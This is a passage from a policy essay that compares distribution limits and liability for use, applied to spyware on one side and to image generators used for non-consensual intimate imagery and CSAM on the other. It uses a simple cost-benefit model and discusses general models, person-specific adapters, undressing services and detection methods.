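Spyware and image generators are both easy to copy, and limits on supplying either work best against identifiable businesses that profit from abuse. A company that charges per image to digitally undress people is such a business, like the spyware vendor FinFisher. A volunteer who posts an adapter for an image generator is more like a hobbyist who publishes an exploit.

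The spyware trade has few sellers, and their customers are mostly governments, so officials can review each sale, and a refusal can leave the buyer without the product. European licensing still stopped little, since officials refused only about 4% of applications to export surveillance technology in 2024. *r* was low there largely because governments approved the sales or failed to enforce the rule. With published weights, *r* is low because there is no sale to refuse, so stricter officials would not raise it much.

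Liability for use also does almost nothing against spyware sold to governments, since a government that spies on journalists is unlikely to prosecute its own agents. That makes limits on supply attractive even if they stop little. Anderljung and Hazell similarly argue that the United States restricted exports of AI chips partly because it could not stop the Chinese government from misusing them later. By contrast, people who make NCII are mostly private individuals whom local police can arrest. They are hard to detect, but more investigators and faster cooperation from platforms could help, so governments have less reason to give up on liability.

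Engineers can fix the flaws that intrusion software exploits. Once people update their phones, the old exploit stops working on them, and the spyware company has to find or buy another. Stolen copies of spyware therefore become less useful, and customers cut off from the seller lose access to new exploits. An image generator doesn't depend on new exploits, so a downloaded copy works as well years later as it did at first. A woman can't install an update that stops someone from using her photograph to make a fake image. Platforms can delete copies of a picture, but they can't erase it from people's computers or make people forget it.

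Mai and colleagues explain why reporting flaws privately, as security researchers do, doesn't work well for abusive images. No equivalent exists of the coordinating bodies that pass on reports of software flaws, and the owner of an undressing service profits from the abuse the researchers have found. Telling the owner which detection method caught the service would help the owner avoid it. The exemptions for vulnerability disclosure that repaired the export control on intrusion software therefore have no close counterpart for image generators.

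Intrusion tools also have great defensive value. If a limit stops a bank from testing its network, the bank's customers become less safe, so *c* includes harm to people who never use the tool. Image generators do much less to protect people, apart from producing sample fakes for training detectors. Limits on them mainly deprive lawful users of creative freedom, privacy and income. But these users far outnumber penetration testers, so the total loss *cL* may still be large.

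Kapoor and colleagues contrasted the two technologies in 2024. They judged that open models then added little risk in finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. For NCII they found a greater added risk and weaker defences. In judging the risk from hacking, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. AI models have since become so much better at hacking that the US government briefly placed two of them under export controls. The contrast in defences has held up better, because engineers can use an AI model to find and repair flaws before an attacker finds them, while no image model can protect a person's likeness in a similar way.

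### Four cases

The value of a distribution limit depends heavily on how many lawful users the tool has for each abuser. With *r* = 0.3, *d* = 0.1 and *h* = 1, adding such a limit to liability for use is worthwhile if *c* is below 0.27 × *N* ÷ *L*. That threshold is 0.0027 for a general tool with a hundred lawful users per abuser, and 0.27 for a tool with one lawful user per abuser.

The case for restricting a general image model is strongest before its release, when nobody has a copy. Liability is weakest then. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that courts can't enforce liability before a release, and that it is hard to blame a developer when a malicious user has intervened. For example, a 2025 Arkansas law lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards, but only after somebody has used the generator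 to make a deepfake.

Whether a limit on distribution is worthwhile depends heavily on what the model adds to those already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a release adds minimal risk if it only repeats what people can already do cheaply. If nine-tenths of the 10,000 abusers in the example would do equally well with an existing model, *N* falls to 1,000, and the limit is worthwhile only if *c* is below 0.00027. This reasoning is weaker when many developers apply it in turn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each release looks harmless compared with the one before.

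Banning all release would deprive lawful users of a great deal, but a developer can instead filter the training data or release the model in stages, first as a hosted service to learn how people misuse it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends basing each release decision on testable safety criteria and delaying release where a model fails them. These measures burden lawful users much less than a ban, but they suit large companies better than small ones. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* warns that stricter duties could unintentionally criminalise researchers who share weights and impose expensive filtering on start-ups that merely adapt a model. A duty to adopt safeguards therefore seems right for developers whose new model would make abuse substantially easier, but the case for applying it to every small variation is weak.

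Once a general model is public, liability for use prevents more harm than limits on distribution. A ban on having or sharing the model burdens artists and researchers, while abusers keep their copies. Something like this happened when Runway withdrew an image model in 2024 and other users soon reposted it. Governments would do better to punish misuse of such a model and require safeguards in its successors. A model that very few people have downloaded might be an exception, because withdrawing it quickly could still stop most of its spread.

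An adapter that depicts a real person usually has far fewer lawful users than a general model, and its misuse harms one identifiable person. If half of the people who download it want fan art, limiting its distribution is worthwhile as long as the loss to each of them is no more than about a quarter of the harm that one abuser does. Most fans would lose much less than that. An adapter made to produce CSAM has no lawful users except authorised investigators, so any reduction in harm justifies removing it.

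Hosts may soon be able to find such files more easily. Mai and colleagues describe a method that feeds random noise through a model with an adapter attached and examines the network's internal activity. It can recognise adapters specialised for CSAM without generating a picture, so a host could check uploads without breaking the law. It cannot yet tell whom an adapter depicts, which matters for NCII. It also would not help a woman whose colleague trains an adapter at home and never uploads it. Private individuals seem to be increasingly common targets. Mai and colleagues cite a study of one anonymous forum in which non-celebrities made up 55.8% of targets, up from 4.7% in earlier research. When an adapter is never uploaded, the victim's only protection is the law against making the picture or the generator.

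Enforcement against undressing services is the easiest to justify but among the harder to carry out. Hardly anyone loses anything of value when such a service closes, unless it reliably checks consent, so even a small *r* is worthwhile. Demand is very large. Mai and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 40 million visitors a month to such websites. Closed services can return under new addresses, as the services that flood websites with traffic did after police seized them. The main argument against pursuing undressing services is the cost of having to do it repeatedly.

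The duties that Shultz and colleagues want to place on payment companies and app stores could make closing hosted services easier, because a new web address doesn't give a service a new way to collect money. These duties could also reduce the number of customers who find the services by chance. Closing a hosted service may also give police records that identify its customers, so limits on distribution and liability for use can support each other.
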